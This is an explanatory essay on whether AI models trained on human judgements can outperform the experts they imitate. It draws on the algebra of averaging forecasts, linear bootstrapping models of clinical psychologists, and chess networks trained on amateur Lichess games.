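# Would AI modelled on skilled humans out-judge them? Evidence from decisions, consequences and science

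## What it would mean for an AI modelled on humans to judge better than they do

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns by predicting text. For each passage in its training data, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token the writer used. People wrote most of that text, so a natural guess is that the finished system can at best match them. It may contain more facts than any one person knows, but it would judge a hard case as a skilled person would, mistakes included. A human ceiling is the supposed limit at which a system that learned from people stops improving because it has matched them, and whether judgement has such a ceiling is still disputed.

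Most of what people mean by judgement falls into three kinds, and a baker uses all of them. Decision-making is choosing between actions when the results are uncertain, such as whether to lease a second shop. Consequence reasoning is working out what would follow from an action, such as how many regulars she would lose if she raised the price of bread by a tenth. Scientific judgement is deciding what to believe on the evidence so far and which test to run next. She needs it when her loaves have been collapsing all week and she can change only the flour, the yeast or the oven in tomorrow's batch. Events usually show whether she was right, though this may take years, and if she turns down the lease she never learns how the second shop would have done.

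### Imitation, ratings and outcomes

"Modelled on humans" can describe different kinds of training, and the case that a model can't surpass the humans it learned from is much stronger for some kinds than for others. In imitation training, developers adjust a model to reproduce what people wrote, chose or did. Predicting the next token of human text is the biggest example. Paying people to write good answers and training a model on them is still imitation, with more weight on the people who were paid, as the economist Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*.

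In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that earn high grades. The target is then what people approve of when they see it, which can be very different from what they would have written themselves.

Outcome training rewards a system when its answer turns out right or its action succeeds, whether or not a human would have done the same. It often starts with a system already trained to imitate humans. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof-checking program. AlphaProof was modelled on humans at the start, but its later rewards didn't depend on matching them.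 If such a system beats people, we can therefore infer fairly little about whether imitation alone would have been enough.

The difference between a rating and an outcome depends more on timing than on whether a human is involved. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who grades a cake from its recipe is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it tasted good is supplying an outcome. Developers have been moving towards outcomes, a shift that Cunningham (2026) dates in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* to roughly the previous 18 months.

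### Better than which humans, and on what test

"Better than humans" is just as vague. Cunningham's 2023 essay sets out four standards of comparison: the typical expert, the averaged answer of many experts, the best single expert, and the best expert on each separate question. Let $a$ be the true answer to a question, $h_i$ the answer of expert $i$ out of $n$, and $E$ an average over questions. A computer meets a standard if its average squared error is no larger than the quantity the table gives for that standard. The table's numbers come from a made-up case with two questions, where the true answer to both is 100. Judges A, B and C answer 80, 110 and 125 to the first question, and 120, 125 and 130 to the second.

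| Standard | Error the computer has to beat | First question | Second question | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ | 375 | 642 | 508 |
| Averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i)^2]$ | 25 | 625 | 325 |
| Best single expert (judge B) | $\min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ | 100 | 625 | 362.5 |
| Best expert on each question | $E[\min_i (a-h_i)^2]$ | 100 | 400 | 250 |

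Whether the averaged answer or the best single expert is harder to beat depends on the question. On the first question, the average (105) is closer to the correct answer than any judge's estimate. On the second, judge A's estimate (120) is closer than the average (125).

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet every standard except the one he calls "super-strong", which is set by the best expert on each question. He thinks reaching that one takes more than averaging and pooling specialists. The first question is a small exception, since the plain average is off by 5 there and the nearest judge by 10. In a panel of a hundred, though, somebody usually lands very near the truth by luck, so the average will seldom beat the closest guess. Nobody could know beforehand whose guess to trust, so no real group of advisers could meet this standard either.

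Whether an AI outperforms humans can depend entirely on which humans it is compared with. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A machine that scored 65% would beat the student but fall well short of the medallist.

Comparisons between AI and people also depend on the conditions each works under. Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked GPT-4, and people paid £2 for a 13-minute task, to think of creative uses for a rope or a pencil. GPT-4 scored perhaps one standard deviation above the average person, and the gap shrank when the researchers counted only each respondent's best idea. It's hard to know how much such a short, low-paid task reveals about human creativity. Comparing a doctor who has no reference books with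 a system that has a search engine partly tests the search engine. A program that averages fifty of its own attempts is like a small crowd, so it is fairer to compare it with a crowd of people. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) made that kind of comparison. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined forecasts of 12 language models in that study did as well as those of about 900 people.

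Tests also differ in how they are marked. An outcome-scored test marks answers against what happened or against a proof. An agreement-scored test marks them by how closely they match the opinions or choices of human experts, so a system loses marks when it is right and the experts are wrong. If the experts who wrote the answer key are right nine times in ten, a perfect system scores 90%, while one that copies the experts, mistakes included, scores 100%.

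Cunningham suspects that this hides a lot. Many image-recognition benchmarks, for instance, treat a human labeller's judgement of whether a photograph shows a dog as the correct answer. A tester could avoid relying on labellers by photographing known dogs, or by blurring pictures whose contents are already certain. Other tasks have to rely on human judgement. A sentence, for example, means roughly what readers take it to mean, so no machine can be more right about its meaning than they are.

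### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging helped the three judges enormously on the first question and hardly at all on the second. The reason is a piece of algebra that holds for any set of numbers. Let $m$ be the mean of the judges' answers. Each judge's error then splits into two parts, the distance from the judge to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

$$h_i - a = (h_i - m) + (m - a)$$

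Square both sides and average over the judges. The cross term vanishes, because the distances $h_i - m$ add up to zero, and this remains:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-a)^2 = (m-a)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-m)^2$$

In words, the average squared error equals the squared error of the average plus the spread. Since the spread is never negative, the averaged answer is never worse than the typical judge. (*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) has the same proof for judges with unequal weights.)

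Suppose the true value is 100. If three judges estimate 80, 110 and 125, their mean squared error is 375, which is the squared error of their average (25) plus the variance of their estimates (350). Nearly all of their error comes from disagreement, which averaging removes. If they estimate 120, 125 and 130, the mean squared error is about 642, or 625 plus 17. These judges nearly agree, but their estimates are all too high, so averaging removes little of the error.

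Averaging judgments reduces noise, which is error that varies between judges or between occasions for one judge. It does not reduce shared error, which most judges make in the same direction. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias, and averaging lowers only the random error. If every judge has the same bias $b$ and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ judges has an expected squared error of $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$. With a bias of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 20, the expected squared error is 500 for one judge, 104 for the average of a hundred judges, and about 100 for the average of a million.

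When two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average must be more accurate than the average judge. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) found that many people believe averaging gives no such improvement.

The same identity applies to probabilities. If the truth is set to 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, the squared gap between forecast and truth, averaged over questions, is the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts in which lower is better. Aitchison and colleagues used the identity to explain why language models in a group are often less independent than their number suggests. On 113 forecasting questions, mixing Google's Gemini 3 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5 gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing in a model separately trained on forecasting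 questions gained about 2.7 points. The leading models' forecasts were so alike that averaging them cancelled little error.

### The case for a ceiling

The simplest argument against an AI out-judging the humans it is modelled on is that a perfect copy also copies their mistakes. This is true when the AI learns from a single person, as Cunningham's own formal model shows. If that person writes down everything she has observed, and a computer extrapolates from those observations the way she does, the computer will give her answer to every question, right or wrong. If she writes down only some of what she has observed, the computer will generally do worse than she does.

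Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learned to reason from the experts of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, while one that learned from the experts of three hundred years ago might have explained it in Newtonian terms. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. A system that only studies human thought becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", they write, because it can't test its ideas against the world in this way.

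This argument is persuasive about errors that people share but weaker about everything else. Real training text comes from millions of people who contradict one another, and a model that has to give one answer can't copy them all perfectly.

A separate argument is that training on human ratings limits a model to what the raters can recognise as good. If an expert marks down an odd recipe without baking it, training pushes the model away from that recipe, however good the cake would have been. Silver and Sutton write that relying on this kind of prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling". They are probably right that a ceiling exists, but the argument doesn't establish how high it is. People can often recognise good work that they could never have produced, so the ceiling may be some way above anything the raters could do themselves.

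The last argument is about the supply of human text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Silver and Sutton add that human text can't contain theorems nobody has discovered. A finite stock limits how much a model can improve by training on more human text, but it doesn't determine whether the model will be above or below human level when the text runs out.

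The track record gives the ceiling some support. In early 2026, Cunningham judged that language models trained on human judgement had rarely surpassed human experts, while models trained against the real world had begun to, though he described this as a broad pattern with exceptions. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a system of language models that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. It found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres. He also notes that most benchmarks consist of questions whose answers people already know, so they may fail to detect some superhuman performance.

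### The case against

Cunningham's 2023 essay lists five mechanisms by which a pure imitator could beat the people it imitates. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the first three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using an artificial world. They made up a network of facts about fictional people and places and gave simulated experts partial, partly false knowledge of it. They then trained a language model on paragraphs generated by these experts. Because they had made up the facts, they could check the model against the truth.

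A model that always gives its most probable answer can cancel out people's random errors, much as a majority vote does. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only a fifth of the facts and wrong at random about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly because the experts' right answers coincided and their errors were scattered. When the model instead drew its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it did only about as well as the experts. Similarly, in *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on real people's chess games, and it could outplay every player in its data. This works only when people's errors are independent, so it doesn't correct errors they share.

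**Specialization.** People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to a question about fish will sound like an ichthyologist. It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if

$$E[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)] > 0$$

where $r$ is the quality of an expert's answer to a question and $g$ is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. Whoever knows better has to be, on the whole, the one who does the writing. Where this held strongly and the experts were numerous, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. Cunningham's algebra shows the reverse case as well. If two specialists both write about everything, the computer plausibly learns a blend of the two and does worse than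 either on that person's own ground.

In **interpolation**, the model answers a question that none of its sources could. A simplified version of Cunningham's example uses three hidden numbers, say 5, 3 and 2. One person has learned that they add up to 10, and that the total is 4 if the second number is counted as negative, so she can work out that the second number is 3. Another person has also learned that they add up to 10, and that the total is 6 if the third number is counted as negative, so he can work out that the third number is 2. Neither can work out the first number minus the other two. Someone who reads both people's notes can, because the first number must be 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, and 5 − 3 − 2 = 0.

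Language models combine different experts' knowledge less reliably than the calculations suggest. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that took two steps to answer, with each step known only to a different expert. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for crude guessing based on which names and relations tend to occur together. It got more than 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step. Cunningham admitted in 2023 that he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could.

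**Priors.** Two readers of the same data can extrapolate differently, and a computer's way of extrapolating may sometimes fit the world better than a person's. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering the law behind them. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would do better the more it understood about how planets move, even if Brahe didn't. Cunningham adds that the model's answer may depend on the wording of the prompt. It may give the theory of the day when asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but follow the true pattern when completing the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

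That claim is about what training would reward, but a model may not learn the law in practice. The same supplement includes this caveat in a note, which mentions experiments in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

**Tacit knowledge.** People can tell a persuasive paragraph from a dull one without being able to write the persuasive one or explain why it works. A model that has learned to predict their reactions can search through thousands of candidates for the one they would like best. Cunningham cites Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on human evaluations of summaries; people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He is wary of the figure because the raters had an explicit rubric and, as far as he could tell, the human summarisers had no incentive to write for it. The method also relies on ratings, so the model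 will reproduce the raters' consistent errors.

Together, the five show that an AI is not necessarily limited to human performance just because it learned from people. How much they add in practice is an empirical question. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had, which is the part a scientist would care about most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes a different argument about the ceiling. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text is harder than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor each large number, which no one can do when the primes are big enough. The results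 section of a scientific paper is a milder case, since the researchers only had to report what the experiment did, while the model has to guess it. Similarly, a mind that could foresee exactly which mistakes someone will make would not have to be prone to them itself.

The point refutes only the inference that training on human-written text must stop rewarding improvement once a model reaches the human level. It doesn't establish how capable a trained model will become. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT model won't learn to factor the product of two large primes, so it will keep losing points on a list of such products and their factors. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that such models should become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he raised a further difficulty in his reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The training target alone doesn't determine whether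 a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. If a model solves problems chiefly by reproducing human steps of reasoning, its practical judgement could stay close to the human level for a long time, whatever the theoretical limit.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had made a bolder suggestion the month before, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict people well, a network has to learn the thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things that produce their behaviour. Having learned how those traits combine, it could work out what a person far wiser than any real one would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He may be right, but the training text contains no such person to check the model against, and it contains a great deal about what ordinary people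 imagine wisdom sounds like. If a model reproduced that imagined wisdom instead, the error would be hard to detect without a test that scored its answers by their outcomes.

### How far outcomes can reach

Outcome training avoids most of this dispute because the reward comes from something like a proof checker or a month's takings, not a rater's opinion. The difficulty is finding suitable outcomes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward but not open-ended ones. They propose basing rewards on things that people already measure, such as heart rates, exam results, sales and carbon dioxide levels. However, a lease on a second shop produces only one result, over several years, and some people hold that world events are too unpredictable for any machine to forecast them much better than humans do.

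Sutskever, too, had grown more doubtful by November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours, and he thought a classmate who did well after 100 hours would have the better career. If he is right, a model could outdo every human at tasks where outcomes are quick and plentiful and still not be much help to the baker with her lease.

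## Linear models of clinical psychologists

Decades before language models, psychologists built linear formulas that imitated skilled people and tested whether the formulas judged better than the people did. These formulas multiply each piece of information about a case by a fixed weight and add up the results. They are simple enough that we can work out where their advantage over a person comes from, which is much harder with a language model.

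The work grew out of a long dispute over whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and concluded that formulas did. It also describes a later review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, in which formulas were usually at least as accurate as people, though people sometimes did better. Most of these formulas were fitted to the recorded outcomes of earlier cases. This is a small-scale form of training on outcomes, so their success is little evidence about models that imitate people.

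In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked what to do when there are no records of outcomes. He gave the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. The psychologist also gets tired, bored and distracted, and so judges the same case differently on different days. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own past judgements. The formula might keep the psychologist's general policy and remove the day-to-day variation.

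### The experiment

The data came from Meehl, who in the mid-1950s collected the personality-test results of 861 male psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. The test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields 11 scores, most of which show how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder. The hospitals had diagnosed 47% of the men as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinicians, who saw only the scores, rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) reports that 13 were staff psychologists and 16 were trainees.

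For each clinician, Goldberg ran a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the 11 scores that comes closest to the clinician's ratings. The regression did not use the real diagnoses. This is imitation training with about a dozen adjustable numbers. Goldberg then compared each clinician's validity with that of the clinician's model. Validity here means the correlation between the ratings and the real diagnoses (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one).

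Twenty-five of the 29 models were more valid than the clinicians they copied. To check whether this would hold for new patients, Goldberg fitted the models to some of the profiles and compared clinician and model on the others. The model was more valid in 86% of comparisons when he fitted the models to half the profiles, 79% when he used a seventh (123 patients) and 72% when he used a tenth.

Hospital staff made the diagnoses used as the answer key, mainly from the patients' behaviour, but they had the MMPI results for more than half of the men, as Ganzach (1998) explains in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*. This weakens the key, because it partly records how other clinicians read the same test. Only three of the seven samples were definitely diagnosed without the scores. The typical model did better than the typical clinician in the two smaller ones (77 and 42 patients). It did worse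 in the largest (181 patients), with a validity of .13 against the clinician's .20. Those 300 patients alone are not convincing evidence that the models were better.

### When a model beats the person it copies

Goldberg worked out the conditions for a model to win from the lens model equation, which breaks a judge's validity into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the clinician's validity.
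- $R_s$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the weighted sum that fits them best. It is high if the clinician combines the scores in a consistent, additive way.
- $R_e$ is the same thing for the diagnoses, the correlation between them and the weighted sum that fits them best. It measures how far any weighted sum of these scores could predict the illness.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the clinician's weights amount to the right ones.
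- $C$ is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the clinician notices something real that adding up scores can't express, such as a telling combination of two of them.

The equation comes from rescaling the ratings and the diagnoses to a standard deviation of 1 and splitting each into two parts. The ratings split into a part that the weighted sum reproduces, with standard deviation $R_s$, and a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The diagnoses split in the same way. A regression's remainder is uncorrelated with the scores used in the regression, so neither remainder can correlate with the reproducible part of the other variable. The equation therefore has two products, one for the two reproducible parts and one for the two remainders.

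The model has no remainder, because its ratings are a weighted sum and nothing else. Set $R_s$ to 1 and the second term vanishes, which leaves the model with a validity of $G\,R_e$. Subtracting the clinician's validity gives the gain from replacing the clinician with the model:

$$\text{gain} = G\,R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model gains accuracy by being perfectly consistent and loses any skill of the clinician's that no weighted sum can capture. For the typical clinician, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ .46, $R_s$ .77 and $C$ .08. Consistency therefore added .68 × .46 × .23, or about .07, and the lost skill subtracted .08 × .89 × .64, or a little under .05. The difference is just under .03, which matches the rise from .28 to .31 that Goldberg measured.

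### One clinician, or all of them

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient into what he called a composite judge, and fitted a model to it.

| Who or what rated the patients | Validity |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Typical model of one clinician | .31 |
| Model of the composite judge | .33 |
| Composite judge | .35 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Most accurate model of one clinician | .43 |
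| Simple formula based on real diagnoses | .44 |
| Best possible weights for these 861 patients | .46 |

The linear model of the composite judge was slightly less accurate than the composite judge itself. Averaging 29 clinicians had already cancelled most of their noise, raising $R_s$ from .77 to .89, so the model's perfect consistency added only about .04 to accuracy. Averaging had also raised $C$ from .08 to .13, presumably because the clinicians shared nonlinear insights but made different mistakes. The linear model discards those insights, which lowered accuracy by about .05.

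The typical model was better than the typical expert, but worse than the average of all the experts' judgments and well short of the best single expert. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally help more than modelling them. But pooling takes more work, because every clinician has to rate every patient, whereas a model needs a clinician only once, to build it.

The most accurate model, a copy of the clinician who ranked third, beat the most accurate clinician, .43 to .39. But Goldberg could identify that model only because he had the diagnoses. He looked for a way to find it without them, and neither a clinician's consistency nor agreement with the group was a reliable guide.

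Models of judges have done better than this in other studies. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes one in which 98 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 others. The model of each student was more accurate than that student, and most of the models beat both the most accurate student and the students' combined forecast.

A formula based on real diagnoses, which adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two, beat all 29 staff psychologists and trainees. Ganzach reports that the staff psychologists' validity averaged .285 and the trainees' .281. Clinical lore held that the pattern of the scores mattered far more than any sum, and Meehl had predicted that such a formula would beat trainees but lose to skilled clinicians.

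### How much of the clinician is in the model

Researchers call the method judgmental bootstrapping, as if forecasters could lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Goldberg thought it worked because the model distils a sound policy from erratic behaviour. If so, the clinician's weights should be better than weights from somewhere else. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by generating 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so that every piece of information counted in the sensible direction. They also tried giving every item the same weight. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports these average validities:

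| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings, predicted by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses, by an artificial rule | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

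Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better every time. The exact weights hardly matter as long as each has the right sign. For example, adding one item to twice another gives nearly the same ranking as doubling the first item instead (the two sums correlate at .80 even if the items are unrelated). In the ellipse task, the linear models of the judges still did better than the judges themselves, although the experimenters' rule wasn't additive.

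This weighs against the idea that imitation extracts hidden expertise. The judges seem to have contributed only the list of variables and which direction was bad for each, and the models' consistency seems to explain the rest of their performance. People still have an important job. Dawes and Corrigan thought the whole skill lay in choosing the right variables and then adding them up.

It also means that a copy reproduces a bad policy in full. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. A model reproduced their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The experts shared this error, so neither averaging their ratings nor copying them would have removed it.

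Ganzach's 1998 paper is evidence in the clinicians' favour. He reanalysed the same 861 patients to find what the linear models had been leaving out. The clinicians were responding to how widely the scores were scattered. Someone with one very high psychotic score and one low score is more likely to be psychotic than someone with two middling scores, because at the time a single strong symptom was enough for the diagnosis. When Ganzach added two measures of scatter to the best linear formula, with weights taken from a different set of patients, its validity rose from .44 to .46. When he swapped the two sets of patients, it rose from .41 to .45. The result did not depend on the patients whose diagnosing staff had seen the test.

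The improvement is small, but it came from studying the clinicians. Goldberg had earlier checked 65 of the nonlinear rules clinicians commonly used against the diagnoses, and only one correlated significantly with a linear formula's errors, about as many as chance would produce. A model more flexible than a weighted sum might have learned the scatter rule from the ratings alone.

### How general the gain is

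In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), the economist Colin Camerer compared the lens model's conditions for success with results from many studies and concluded that modelling improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Modelling helps, as the equation shows, because people are nearly always somewhat inconsistent, and this usually lowers their accuracy more than any knowledge not captured by a weighted sum raises it. The gain is slight because the model still uses the person's own weights, which limit its accuracy.

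In 1979 Dawes knew of only one published exception, and it depended on how the researcher had entered the numbers. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them did better than their models. Several of the financial ratios they used had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg corrected for that, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities would have sorted 80% of them correctly, against 74% for the average officer.

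In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) combined results from 259 task settings, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The average validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models, but the models' advantage was .11 over novices and only .01 over experts. Experts had a much higher $C$ (.17, against .03 for novices), so a linear copy loses more of the judge's validity when the judge is an expert. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, often with two or three invented cues, and Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity from the equation without testing the models on new cases.

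Kaufmann and Wittmann included only realistic tasks and left out studies in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks the average gain was .07, and by their count the model did better than the judges in 42. They too found a smaller gain over experts (.03) than over novices (.12), and the margin of error for experts included zero. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the overall gain rose to .23, and the gain over experts now seemed slightly larger than the gain over novices. This reversal is hard to interpret. Only one of their studies had experts and novices do the same tasks, which were weather forecasts, and there the models did no better than either group.

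The figure for experts matters most for the question of a ceiling. Linear models reliably outperform the novices they copy, but their improvement over experts is small and may not exist.

### What the scores leave out

In most of these studies, the judge was given only the numerical scores used in the formula. A clinician normally meets the patient and may notice something that no score records. The same worry arises when language models diagnose patients from written case reports. Meehl called such facts broken-leg cues. A formula for betting on racehorses, for example, will do badly if it leaves out a broken leg that anybody at the track can see. Armstrong wrote that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem, but an experiment that gives the judge only the coded scores could hardly have revealed it.

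Some evidence supports the objection. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the models' advantage was .10 when researchers gave the judges the information and .05 when judges had to find or assess it themselves. Armstrong describes a study of 116 interviewers who assessed 26,197 conscripts for the Israeli army. The interviewers' overall predictions correlated .230 with later disciplinary records, while the predictions of models of the interviewers correlated .216. He attributes this to a bad rule, since the interviewers gave credit for independence, which is no sign that a conscript will stay out of trouble.

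Dawes replied that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He limited his claim to cases where the person and the formula use the same codable information, and he knew of no such study in which the person had predicted better. His best example is Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long they had lived. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with survival time, but a formula that used the doctors' coded observations predicted it.

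That formula took its weights from the survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann's tables also show that copying the doctors instead produced a gain of −.01. The doctors had seen what mattered on the slides, but their ratings held no useful information about how to weigh it.

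## Chess and Go programs trained on human games

Goldberg's formulas beat the typical clinician partly because a weighted sum always gives the same answer for the same case. A neural network trained on human choices may not be as consistent. If chess players find the best move in some position 40% of the time, a network that copies them accurately will give that move a probability of 40%, and it will also reproduce the probabilities of their blunders. Whether it plays better than they do depends on how it uses those probabilities to choose a move.

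Zhang and colleagues worked out when a model trained on experts can outperform them. They call this transcendence, which they define as scoring higher, on average, than the best single expert who contributed to the training data.

### Why a perfect copy is only average

Suppose that $k$ players contribute equally to the data on every position, and that player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. With unlimited data, the model that predicts best is the average of the players:

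$$\hat f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

If the model picks its moves at random with these probabilities, the effect is the same as drawing one of the players by lot for each move. Its average reward $R$ is therefore the mean of theirs:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A mean can't exceed the largest number averaged, so a perfect copy that plays this way never beats the best player.

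The way out is a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it chooses:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier moves, and near zero the model always plays its most probable move. Here is a made-up position in which one move wins the enemy queen and two others are blunders.

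| | Wins the queen | Blunder A | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Copy of both, temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Copy, temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Copy, temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Copy, temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. Each player splits her vote among the moves in proportion to how often she would play them, so the good move can win here even though it is neither player's favourite.

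The vote goes badly wrong when the players share an error. If player 2 also preferred blunder A, the copy would give that blunder a 60% probability, and at a temperature of 0.1 it would play the good move less than 2% of the time, far less often than either player. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always making its most probable choice.

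They also prove that it works in two idealised cases, both of which assume that mistakes are random in a way that real players' mistakes are not. One is a single expert who knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, like Goldberg's tired psychologist. The other is a group of specialists who each play perfectly in their own kind of position and at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 20 legal moves, the right move gets a probability of 14.5% and each wrong one gets 4.5%, so a low-temperature copy always plays correctly.

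### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million adjustable numbers on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained each network only on games by players rated up to a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, according to *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on a newer network for predicting human moves. Even the highest cutoff therefore excluded every strong player. The networks received each game as a string of moves and a result, without the board, the rules or any ratings. They forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

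Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine that can play below full strength, at settings rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They passed their cutoffs only at low temperatures. The first network was about 500 points above its cutoff, so under the usual rating formula it should score about 95% against even the strongest players it learned from. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not pass its cutoff.

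Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that weak players lose through rare, decisive blunders. A player may play sensibly for most of a game and then give away a rook. If different people go wrong in different ways, a low temperature removes most of these moves. To check, they took 100 games that the first network had played against the weakest Stockfish setting. For each of the network's moves, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

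They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, players' moves did vary most in the group rated up to 1000 and least in the group rated up to 1500. But nearly every middlegame position is unique, so those positions come mainly from openings and endgames, and the measure misses much of the play in which blunders happen.

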